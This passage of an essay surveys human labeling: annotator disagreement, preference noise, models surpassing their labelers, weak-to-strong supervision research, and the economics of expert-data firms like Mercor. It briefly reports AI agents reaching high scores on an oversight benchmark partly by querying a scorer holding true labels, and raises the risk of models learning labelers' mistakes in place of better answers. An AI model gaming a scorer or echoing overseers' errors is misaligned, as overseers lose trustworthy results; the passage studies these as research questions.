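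Aroyo and Welty object that detailed guidelines produce agreement by forcing annotators to make choices they don't believe in. One set of guidelines from 2002 required annotators to treat locations as fixed, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her going elsewhere to get away from the city. This is a good objection if the labels are supposed to show what a sentence means. It is weaker if a social media company is using the labels to enforce its own policy, because the policy defines what counts as a violation.

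Disagreement between labelers is part of the result in descriptive labeling, but in prescriptive labeling it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues recommend finding out which. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the guidelines are sensible.

### How predictable emotion labels are

The label "angry" on an online comment could describe the writer's feelings or a reader's impression. If it describes the writer's feelings, it is an estimating label, because all of the comment's readers could mistake a joke for anger. Emotion datasets mostly record readers' impressions, which vary from reader to reader.

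In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) asked how well any model could predict those impressions. If 70% of readers would call a comment angry, the best possible prediction is "angry", and it will still disagree with a randomly chosen reader 30% of the time. Averaging this unavoidable error over all comments gives the lowest error rate a model can reach on the same text and readers.

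Nobody knows the true split among readers, such as the 70% here. GoEmotions, a widely used set of Reddit comments, has only about 3.4 annotators per comment. If readers in general would split 60 to 40, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), which makes an ambiguous comment look clear. Simple estimates of the unavoidable error are therefore too low, and methods that correct for this can produce estimates that are too high.

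Inoshita tested a classifier that chose among seven categories and was wrong 38.8% of the time. Estimates of how much of that error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The share can't exceed 100%, so at least one estimate was too high. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable, which means the classifier might be able to improve a lot or hardly at all.

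Even estimates of unavoidable error depend on how carefully people label. Irony at first looked more ambiguous than offensiveness, but after a correction for careless labeling, the most cautious estimates of unavoidable error were almost the same, at 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness. Inoshita also stresses that these limits apply to a particular group of annotators and set of categories, so they don't show how well a model could detect a person's true emotion.

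### Noise in preferences

A model can also outperform individual people at predicting preferences. Suppose 60% of users prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. A randomly chosen user matches the majority 60% of the time, and a vote among five randomly chosen users matches it 68% of the time. A model that has learned the majority preference matches it every time. As with factual labels, the model also agrees with individual users more often (60%) than they agree with one another (52%).

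By these measures, one person's label is a noisy estimate of what the population wants. But the 40% who prefer B haven't made a mistake, and users' preferences still determine which answer is right. If 11 in every 100 users switched from A to B, most users would prefer B, and the model would be wrong until someone collected new labels.

People also contradict themselves. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly labeled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times on 61 items and the other on 67, though few of the changes involved the label "annoying".

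*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how consistently annotators labeled techniques of social influence. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was about 0.32 between different annotators and 0.44 between annotators' labels and their own earlier ones. Experts' self-agreement was higher, at 0.51. Some of the changes to their labels may have been improvements, because the annotators were learning as they worked.

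A change of mind need not be random either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths again in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed nearly the same sequence as the old ones, shifted by one step.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme cases in data meant for training chatbots. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a different wording. Where two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

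Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers don't reflect any preference. Survey researchers call these *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion but respond because they were asked. In other cases, people form a preference while answering. One annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

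When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from one dataset, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. An annotator who gave everything a harm score of 100 would be perfectly consistent, and the more consistent half had given scores about 13 points higher on average.

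### Labels that mix facts and decisions

Many of the labels in earlier sections are partly estimating and partly defining:

| Label | What all the raters could get wrong | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor grade | What the cells look like across the whole tumor | Where one grade ends and the next begins |
| "Minor revisions" for a proof | Whether each step follows and whether a gap is easy to repair | How much a gap or a missing citation should count |
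| Violation of a content policy | What the post means and whether an existing rule covers it | What the rules forbid |
| "More helpful" reply | Whether the reply is correct | Whether the user wants detail, brevity or comfort |

Two pathologists may disagree about a tumor's grade because one overlooked a patch of abnormal cells, and a better model could correct that mistake. If they saw the same cells but drew the line between two grades differently, the model can only learn where most pathologists draw it. Doctors could decide to move the line after learning which tumors turn out to be dangerous, but they would then be changing the definition of the grades.

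First Proof's editorial board resembled Hart's scorer. Its grade was final for the published results, but if the board called a gap easy to repair and nobody could repair it, the grade was wrong. The organizers could decide how heavily a gap should count.

A company writes its content policy and moderators apply it, so a moderator can misapply a rule even if nobody outside the company would have chosen that rule. Even long guidelines leave gaps. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, and that annotators have to use their own judgment in cases the guidelines don't cover. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on. Without that record, a company can't easily tell a misapplied rule from a missing one, and a model trained on the labels learns the moderators' mistakes and their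 own judgments as if both were policy.

Helpfulness is harder to separate into parts. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the difference. When a rater chooses a confident but wrong answer, that choice can reflect both a real preference for plain speaking and a mistake about the facts.

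Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces part of this confusion to developers who haven't decided what their raters are for. Raters can stand in for the developer, provide evidence about something, or decide as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers took the first approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. They said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favored raters who agreed with them. Selecting raters this way makes sense if they stand in for the developer, but not if they represent the public, because it excludes people who disagree.

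Coyne recommends splitting the question and choosing raters separately for each part. People with relevant knowledge would check a medication dose, the company could choose the chatbot's tone, and a representative group would decide how it handles political controversies. This costs more than collecting a single overall rating, and Coyne concedes that someone still has to decide how much each part counts.

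### Predicting preferences instead of asking

If a model can predict what people would prefer after careful thought, developers might not need to ask them. One argument for this is that people's answers are noisy. Suppose somebody repeats their answer to a yes/no question 80% of the time, and the changes are random slips. By the calculation that gave the proof judges' error rate, each answer then matches their considered preference about 89% of the time. A model that predicted that preference 95% of the time would be a better guide to it than a single answer from the person.

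A model can also represent more people than a company could consult about every comment. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning", which both Röttger and colleagues and Coyne discuss, predicts how individual annotators would judge a comment. The user then chooses which groups make up the simulated jury, and in what proportions.

But the 89% figure depends on people already having a considered preference. The person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 probably had none, and when people form a preference only by answering, there is nothing to predict beforehand. Developers also have to keep asking people, because people change their minds and their answers are the only check on a preference model. Developers can check a tumor detector against biopsies instead.

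Even a perfect prediction of people's decisions would lack the authority of those decisions. On Coyne's account, representatives of the public give a developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they know more than the developer. Similarly, an accurate election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. Hart made the related point that lawyers can predict a ruling, but the judge who makes it is applying the law rather than predicting what a judge will do.

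Whether a prediction can replace asking people depends on the decision. If a chatbot guesses the wrong tone, the user can correct it in a sentence, so prediction with regular checks seems reasonable. Asking about pain takes seconds and a wrong guess can mean the wrong dose, so a doctor should ask any patient who can answer. A company writing a policy on political speech could use predictions to draft the options, but they couldn't replace a representative group's vote, because the vote is meant to let the group decide.

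## Training a model on labels weaker than itself

Even if a model predicts people's considered preferences better than their own answers do, it still has to learn from those inconsistent answers. A model can also become more accurate than its training labels when those labels report facts, as psychologists demonstrated long before chatbots existed.

### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copied

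Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, but the psychologists saw only the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula for each psychologist, predicting their ratings from a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores. The fitting never used the diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied.

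The formulas were only slightly more accurate, with an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. By Goldberg's equations, departing from their own weighted sum lowered the typical psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, but some of the departures were well judged, which raised it by about 0.05. A formula is more accurate than the person it models when removing that person's inconsistency helps more than losing their insight hurts.

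Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to this average reached 0.33, no better than the average, presumably because pooling 29 people had already removed most of the random error. Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning that if the judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a formula fitted to their judgments will repeat it.

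Random and systematic labeling errors can affect a student model differently, even when they are equally frequent. Suppose there are 1,000 messages of ten kinds, 100 of each, and all messages of one kind deserve the same yes/no label. A careless labeler mislabels 20 random messages of each kind, while a misinformed labeler mislabels every message of two kinds and no others. Both are 80% accurate. A student model that learns the most common label for each kind will get all 1,000 messages right if it learns from the careless labeler, but only 800 from the misinformed one.

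### Image classifiers and chess players

Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found a similar improvement with modern models. Crowd workers had sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and their three sets of labels were between 81.9% and 82.8% accurate. Liu and colleagues trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 of the labeled photographs, and the classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate on 10,000 others. Ordinary training gave 85.0%, and most methods designed to resist wrong labels did better.

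However, a single set of labels is easy to outperform. If the three sets had independent errors, at least two of the three labels would be right on about 92% of the photographs, so a simple vote could have matched the best classifier. People were also more accurate than the classifiers on the photographs where the classifiers had low confidence.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when a model that only imitates experts can outperform all of them. If it reproduces the experts' choices in the same proportions, its expected result is the experts' average, which can't be higher than the best expert's. To outperform the best expert, it has to favor the experts' most common choice. Developers can make it do this by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable answer. Suppose 40% of chess players find the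 right move in a position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six blunders. A model that copies these proportions finds the right move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it finds that move almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on records of online chess games, leaving out players rated above a certain level. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because better players' moves vary less, leaving fewer random errors for a vote to remove. Zhang and colleagues write that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way.

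They also stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls this removal of errors "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two other ways to surpass the experts, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". It studies all three with simulated experts who each know different facts.

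### A strong model with a weak teacher

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model play the part of the people. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same strong model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

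PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

In one experiment with images, the weak teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or about 42%.

The results varied widely by task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
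| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and up to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply raters prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The last task is reward modeling, the step of chatbot training that relies most directly on human judgment. Burns and colleagues did not establish why the results were so poor. One possible reason is that the answers counted as correct were the human raters' choices, which would reflect any taste they shared for long or confident replies. A strong model may be able to identify the better reply without being able to predict those tastes.

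Results on language tasks improved when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method sometimes made results worse when the two models were close in ability, perhaps because the student's confidence was then no better a guide than the teacher's labels.

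Burns and colleagues also compared random and learnable errors using science questions. In one version, the weak teachers used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly. The student barely improved on its teachers. In another version, the researchers flipped true labels at random until their error rate matched the teachers', and the student became much more accurate than the labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into each question, which made copying trivial, and the student recovered almost none of the gap.

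These results made the researchers worry that human errors would be easier to imitate than the small models' errors. The largest students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because their earlier training hadn't prepared them to predict a small model's mistakes. But language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including misconceptions. A model trained on human labels could learn to give the labeler's answer even when it could have worked out a better one. The strong models had also probably seen good human answers to similar questions before the experiment, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to bring out.

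### What later experiments added

Labels can help a model even when they are much less accurate than the model itself. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained larger models on small models' answers to multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. They trained a small network to predict from the small model's internal activity whether an answer was right, and kept only the answers it scored highest. Its training questions came from another test, for which true answers were available.

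| Labels used to train the student | Accuracy of OLMo2-13B | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of the teacher's answers | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| The teacher's most trusted answers | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

OLMo2-13B's teacher scored only 43.1% on these tests, and Qwen3-14B's scored 52.6%. Even so, training on its teacher's unfiltered answers raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by almost seven points. Some of that gain may have come from learning how to answer this type of question, which a few wrong answers do little to hinder. Training on its teacher's answers barely helped OLMo2-13B until Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed the untrustworthy ones.

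Other researchers have left out the teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), from Anthropic and others, describes training models on labels they generate themselves, chosen to be coherent with one another. This matched training on the reference labels and beat training on crowd workers' labels at checking mathematical answers, recognizing common misconceptions and judging helpfulness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that the supervision comes from the model's original training on text. If so, the method can bring out what a model has already learned but can't supply a fact that the text lacked.

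AI agents have also made progress on the problem that Burns and colleagues posed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that two people spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. However, the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a program that scored them against the true labels, which is impossible when the truth is unknown. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance.

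### Getting more from weak labelers

When several people supply the labels, a developer can give more weight to the better ones. Statisticians can infer labelers' skill from how often they agree, but Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate it while the model is learning. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among *K* possible answers:

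P(label) = β × P(model gives that label) + (1 − β) / K

Each annotator has their own β, which training adjusts along with the model. If an annotator's labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else, that annotator's β falls and their labels have less influence. The method works even when each item has only one label, which rules out majority voting.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on crowd workers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, accuracy was 84.7% with ordinary training and 92.4% with REALM. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for majority voting and 91.6% for the Dawid–Skene algorithm. The researchers deliberately combined the most and least reliable workers, which probably made the benefit larger than it would be in an ordinary labeling project. REALM made almost no difference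 on emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality. Like majority voting, it can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share.

Another approach is to improve the labels by giving the labeler a critique written by a model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to critique code. On code with naturally occurring language-model errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models found more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. Critiques help less if the labeler can't tell whether they are right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had little success with four methods they tuned by hand, one of which was training a strong model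 to write critiques for a weak one.

Automatic checks can replace the labeler for part of the work. A program can run code against tests, compare a number with a stored answer or verify a proof in Lean. During training, the model makes many attempts, and those that pass become more likely. The model can keep improving after it surpasses human graders, but only at what the program checks. The models rewarded for passing two simple programming tests, for example, hardly improved at programming.

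An imperfect answer key can still help train a stronger model. In a test on competition mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a student model on answers from a weaker model. About 31% of the answers they kept were wrong, yet the student's score rose from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% it reached with true answers. A likely reason is that a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key, as on FrontierMath, so an error in the key usually results in no reward rather than a reward for a mistake.

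### When more labels do harm

Labels harm a model when their errors follow a pattern it can learn and fall on cases it already gets right. Suppose a model already handles nine of the ten kinds of message correctly, so it is 90% accurate. The careless labeler and the misinformed labeler are equally accurate, and both are less accurate than the model. Training on the careless labeler's labels would correct the tenth kind and bring the model to 100%. Training on the misinformed labeler's labels would also correct the tenth kind, but if both kinds that labeler gets wrong are among the nine, the model would learn those errors and fall to 80%.

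Burns and colleagues saw such damage during training. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, the student's accuracy at predicting raters' choices often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it started to learn the teacher's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from a mathematical analysis that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

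Random errors can also do harm if they outnumber the correct labels. In one of Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulations, three annotators labeled questions with two options. One was right 90% of the time, and the other two were right only 10% of the time. Ordinary training on their labels produced a model that was 26% accurate, compared with 78% for one trained on true labels. The annotators' labels were right about 37% of the time, so the model had learned the wrong answer, which was more common, and gave it more consistently than the annotators did. A majority of raters who prefer confident false replies can have the same effect on a chatbot.

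A labeler's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a particular student will learn from them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of two groups of labelers, each with an average squared error of 5. A student trained on one group's labels has an error of 3, while a student trained on the other's has an error of 6, worse than the labelers' own. The student does not learn errors it cannot represent, but it does learn the rest. Choosing labelers by accuracy can thus mean rejecting someone whose many mistakes the student would not have learned.

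Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data, however plentiful, cannot always show which labelers a student should learn from, because the same data can fit opposite answers. Verified labels can settle the question, and the number needed depends on how many differences between the labelers remain unresolved, not on the student's size. The proofs cover only students whose predictions change in proportion to the labels, so they do not apply to the usual way of training a whole language model.

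## What expert feedback is worth and how it is bought

Labels also cost money, and a buyer can waste it even on accurate ones. A label is worth nothing if the buyer would have made the same decision without it. Otherwise, its value is

chance that it changes a decision × average gain from a change × number of times the result is used

The average gain has to include changes for the worse, because a mistaken label can overturn a correct answer.

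Suppose a company has 1,000 yes/no items and can buy expert labels for $50 each. The experts are right 85% of the time and err independently of the company's model. The model is well calibrated, with 97% confidence in its answers on 900 items and 70% on the other 100, so it will make about 27 errors among the 900 and 30 among the 100.

If the company replaced all the model's answers with the experts', it would pay $50,000 to raise the number of errors from 57 to 150. It does better by weighing each label against the model's confidence. One label from an expert who is right 85% of the time isn't enough to overturn an answer that is 97% likely to be right, so labels on the 900 confident answers change nothing. On the 100 uncertain items, following the expert cuts the errors from 30 to 15. Labeling everything costs $50,000 to remove those 15 errors, or about $3,333 each, while labeling only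 the uncertain items costs $5,000, or about $333 each.

On an uncertain item, the expert has a 25.5% chance of correctly contradicting the model and a 10.5% chance of wrongly contradicting it. So the label has a 36% chance of changing the answer and removes 0.15 errors on average. If an error costs the company $1,000, the label is worth $150. If the company uses the same answer in five decisions, each with $1,000 at stake, the label is worth $750.

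Once the model reaches 86% on the uncertain items, a single label can't change any answer, so it adds nothing, but two labels together still can. The company could buy a second label only where the first expert contradicts the model, and change the answer only if the second expert also contradicts it. This would take about 125 labels and remove about 8 errors, at roughly $760 per error, provided the two experts don't make the same mistakes.

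### Overconfident models and hard items

This plan relies on the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model is right on only 80% of the 900 items where its stated confidence is 97%. Expert labels would remove 45 of its 180 errors for $45,000, or $1,000 each, but a company that trusted the 97% figure would not buy the labels.

Checking the claim costs much less. The experts would contradict the model on about 17% of these items if it were right 97% of the time, and on 29% if it were right 80% of the time. Having experts label a random 100 of the 900 items, for $5,000, would probably reveal the lower accuracy. So labels can be worth buying even if they change no individual answer, because they can change how the company treats all 900 items.

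The model can also be underconfident. If it is right 90% of the time on items where its stated confidence is 70%, deferring to experts who are right 85% of the time raises the error rate on those items from 10% to 15%.

An expert's average accuracy can also mislead the buyer. Experts who are right on 86% of the easy items and 72% of the uncertain ones average about 85%. On the 100 uncertain items, they would cut the errors only from 30 to 28, at $2,500 per error removed. Experts who were right on 65% of those items would raise the errors to 35. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking raters were also less accurate on the sentences that the AI found hard. They were still more accurate than the AI on those sentences, but with five or six ratings per sentence, it took about 50 ratings to remove each error.

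### The companies that sell expert judgments

AI developers buy much of their expert feedback from companies that recruit professionals as contractors. Mercor, which published the accounting test, started in 2023 as a recruiting platform. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In July, Mercor's chief executive said that annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

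Most of this money goes to the contractors. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of more than $4 million a day for over 30,000 people, or roughly $130 per person per day. Many work part-time.

Mercor's competitors have also grown quickly. *Human Resources Director* reports that annualized revenue at Handshake, another recruiting company, rose from $550 million to over $1 billion in the first months of 2026. Snorkel AI, which sells finished datasets rather than experts' time, raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026).

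Scale AI has had a harder time, for reasons unrelated to its labelers' accuracy. Meta bought almost half of the company in 2025 and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang. Several clients that compete with Meta then paused their work with Scale, and Scale cut about 14% of its workforce. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that in December 2026 Scale laid off dozens more people from the team that serves leading AI developers. Scale said it was still investing in that business, though it has also turned toward corporate and government customers. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost Meta as a client after a data breach.

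### What experts earn

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI, condensed matter physicists $170, and software engineers up to $120. These rates come from a Bloomberg report summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Such offers are at the top of a very wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by a job board, compares the median hourly rates that different platforms advertised on December 4, 2026:

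| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Part of the spread exists because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The jobs may still differ in difficulty, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work a contractor will get.

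### From ratings to rubrics and tasks

The work these companies sell has also changed. Josh Dzieza, a journalist at The Verge, interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature that Longreads excerpted. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the feature, developers found that training on ratings made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable enough. Models had improved more dependably at programming, where a computer can test whether the code works. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write similar tests for other work.

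Some contractors write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics or write model answers. Some write "stumpers", requests that a current model fails. In what Mercor calls "world-building", teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out a business project and produce a hundred or more documents. Another team uses the documents to write tasks that a model working in the simulated company will fail.

Part of the reason for the change is that a rubric can be used to grade every attempt at a task, while a rating covers only one reply or one pair of replies. Suppose a developer trains a model on a task five times, and the model makes 64 attempts each time. An expert who charged $100 an hour and took 15 minutes per attempt would need 80 hours to grade all 320, at a cost of $8,000. If the same expert instead spent ten hours writing a rubric for an AI judge to apply, it would cost $1,000, or about $3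 per attempt, plus the cost of running the judge. However, a mistake in the rubric would affect all 320 grades, whereas random mistakes by different raters would partly cancel out.

The figures of 64 attempts and five uses come from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They estimated that each attempt would soon take about 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At $15 per million tokens, the retail price of the model Grok 4, the 64 attempts in one use of a task cost $480 in computing, and five uses cost $2,400. A faulty task wastes that money. If a second expert's check lowers the chance of a fault by 10 percentage points, it saves $240 on average (0.10 × $2,400), enough to pay for two hours' work at $120 an hour.

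Erdil and colleagues' company sells such tasks, so it benefits if developers accept the argument. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain later interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and were told that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Developers also buy simulated software environments for models to work in. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack costs up to $300,000. A deal with exclusive rights costs four to five times as much. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on these tasks and environments.

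A task is useful for this kind of training only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so better models shorten a task's useful life. A task the model never solves may be very hard or may have a wrong answer key. Another interviewee wanted a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer.

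That check is especially important when experts are paid for tasks that models fail. Such payment creates the same incentive as the difficulty filter in Humanity's Last Exam, which favored questions with wrong answer keys.

### Why pay falls, and what it does to the labels

Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding over time, with tighter limits and lower pay. A writer called Katya lost her first Mercor project two days after she started, when the company paused and then canceled it. A later project was nearly the same, but she also had to make the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

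A retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If the hourly rate stayed the same, pay per task fell by 56%. Human Resources Director cites a similar case from 2025, in which a contractor rating Google's AI products saw her limit fall from 30 minutes to 15.

The evidence that pay has risen for other work is weaker. The $400 offered to lawyers shows that some expertise is expensive, but not that its price has gone up. But the mix of workers has changed. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026) describes how Snorkel has experts design scenarios and scoring criteria while AI models do much of the checking. This supposedly lets Snorkel pay the experts more. Average pay across the industry could therefore rise while the rate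 for any particular job falls.

Pay cuts alone don't show that models have overtaken the workers, because the supply of workers has also changed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In August 2025, Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each drew 26% more applications, according to Dzieza. People with fewer alternatives will accept less pay for equally accurate labels. But a lawyer with plenty of clients won't work for much less than those clients pay, even if the labels barely improve the model.

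Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor expects 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors, compared with about two-thirds now.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers would need to track pay for the same task, on the same platform and in the same country, before and after models overtook the labelers. They would also need to track pay for a similar task that people still did better than models, to account for changes in the supply of workers. The rate card comes closer to such a comparison than workers' anecdotes do, but it covers only 28 days.

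Low pay and tight deadlines can also make the labels worse. After her time limit fell, the retail specialist turned off the company's monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write prompts that chatbots couldn't answer. If labelers copy answers from the model they are supposed to correct, their labels can't change any decision. In the $50 example, if 30% of the experts' labels were copies, labeling the 100 uncertain items would remove 10.5 errors instead of 15, and the cost per error removed would rise from $333 to $476.

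### Whether demand will shrink or move

Some evidence suggests that demand for experts will shrink as models overtake more of them. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, said her corrections became unnecessary within about a week, according to *Human Resources Director*. Barber and Denain heard that AI developers were doing more of the work in-house, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins and partly to keep their plans secret. That would reduce Mercor's sales but not necessarily the need for experts.

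Others expect demand to move to new fields. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, argues that developers need a wider range of expertise as models become more capable. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one task covered by five or more benchmark questions. These include 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor would profit from filling these gaps, though, and a missing benchmark doesn't show that models do badly in an occupation or that a developer would pay to find out.

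Both forecasts can be right for different experts. The table shows the value of one label when an error costs $1,000, using the same assumptions as the $50 example:

| Model's accuracy on the item | Label from an expert who is right 85% of the time | Label from a specialist who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $150 | $250 |
| 80% | $50 | $150 |
| 86% | $0 | $90 |
| 96% | $0 | $0 |

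As the model improves from 70% to 86%, the ordinary expert's label loses all its value, but the specialist's is still worth $90. A buyer might then stop hiring the ordinary expert and continue to pay the specialist well, though for fewer items. Both labels lose value, so total spending on labels would fall unless the buyer found new tasks that the model did badly.

Adjudication would keep its value longer than routine labeling, because a buyer pays for it only where there is a dispute. Biopsies and follow-up also remain useful after a model overtakes radiologists, but buyers would pay whoever collects the outcomes rather than radiologists for their opinions. Preferences can't become obsolete in the same way, since they define what people want. But users don't need a professional qualification to say which tone they like, so a shift toward preferences might create little work for experts.

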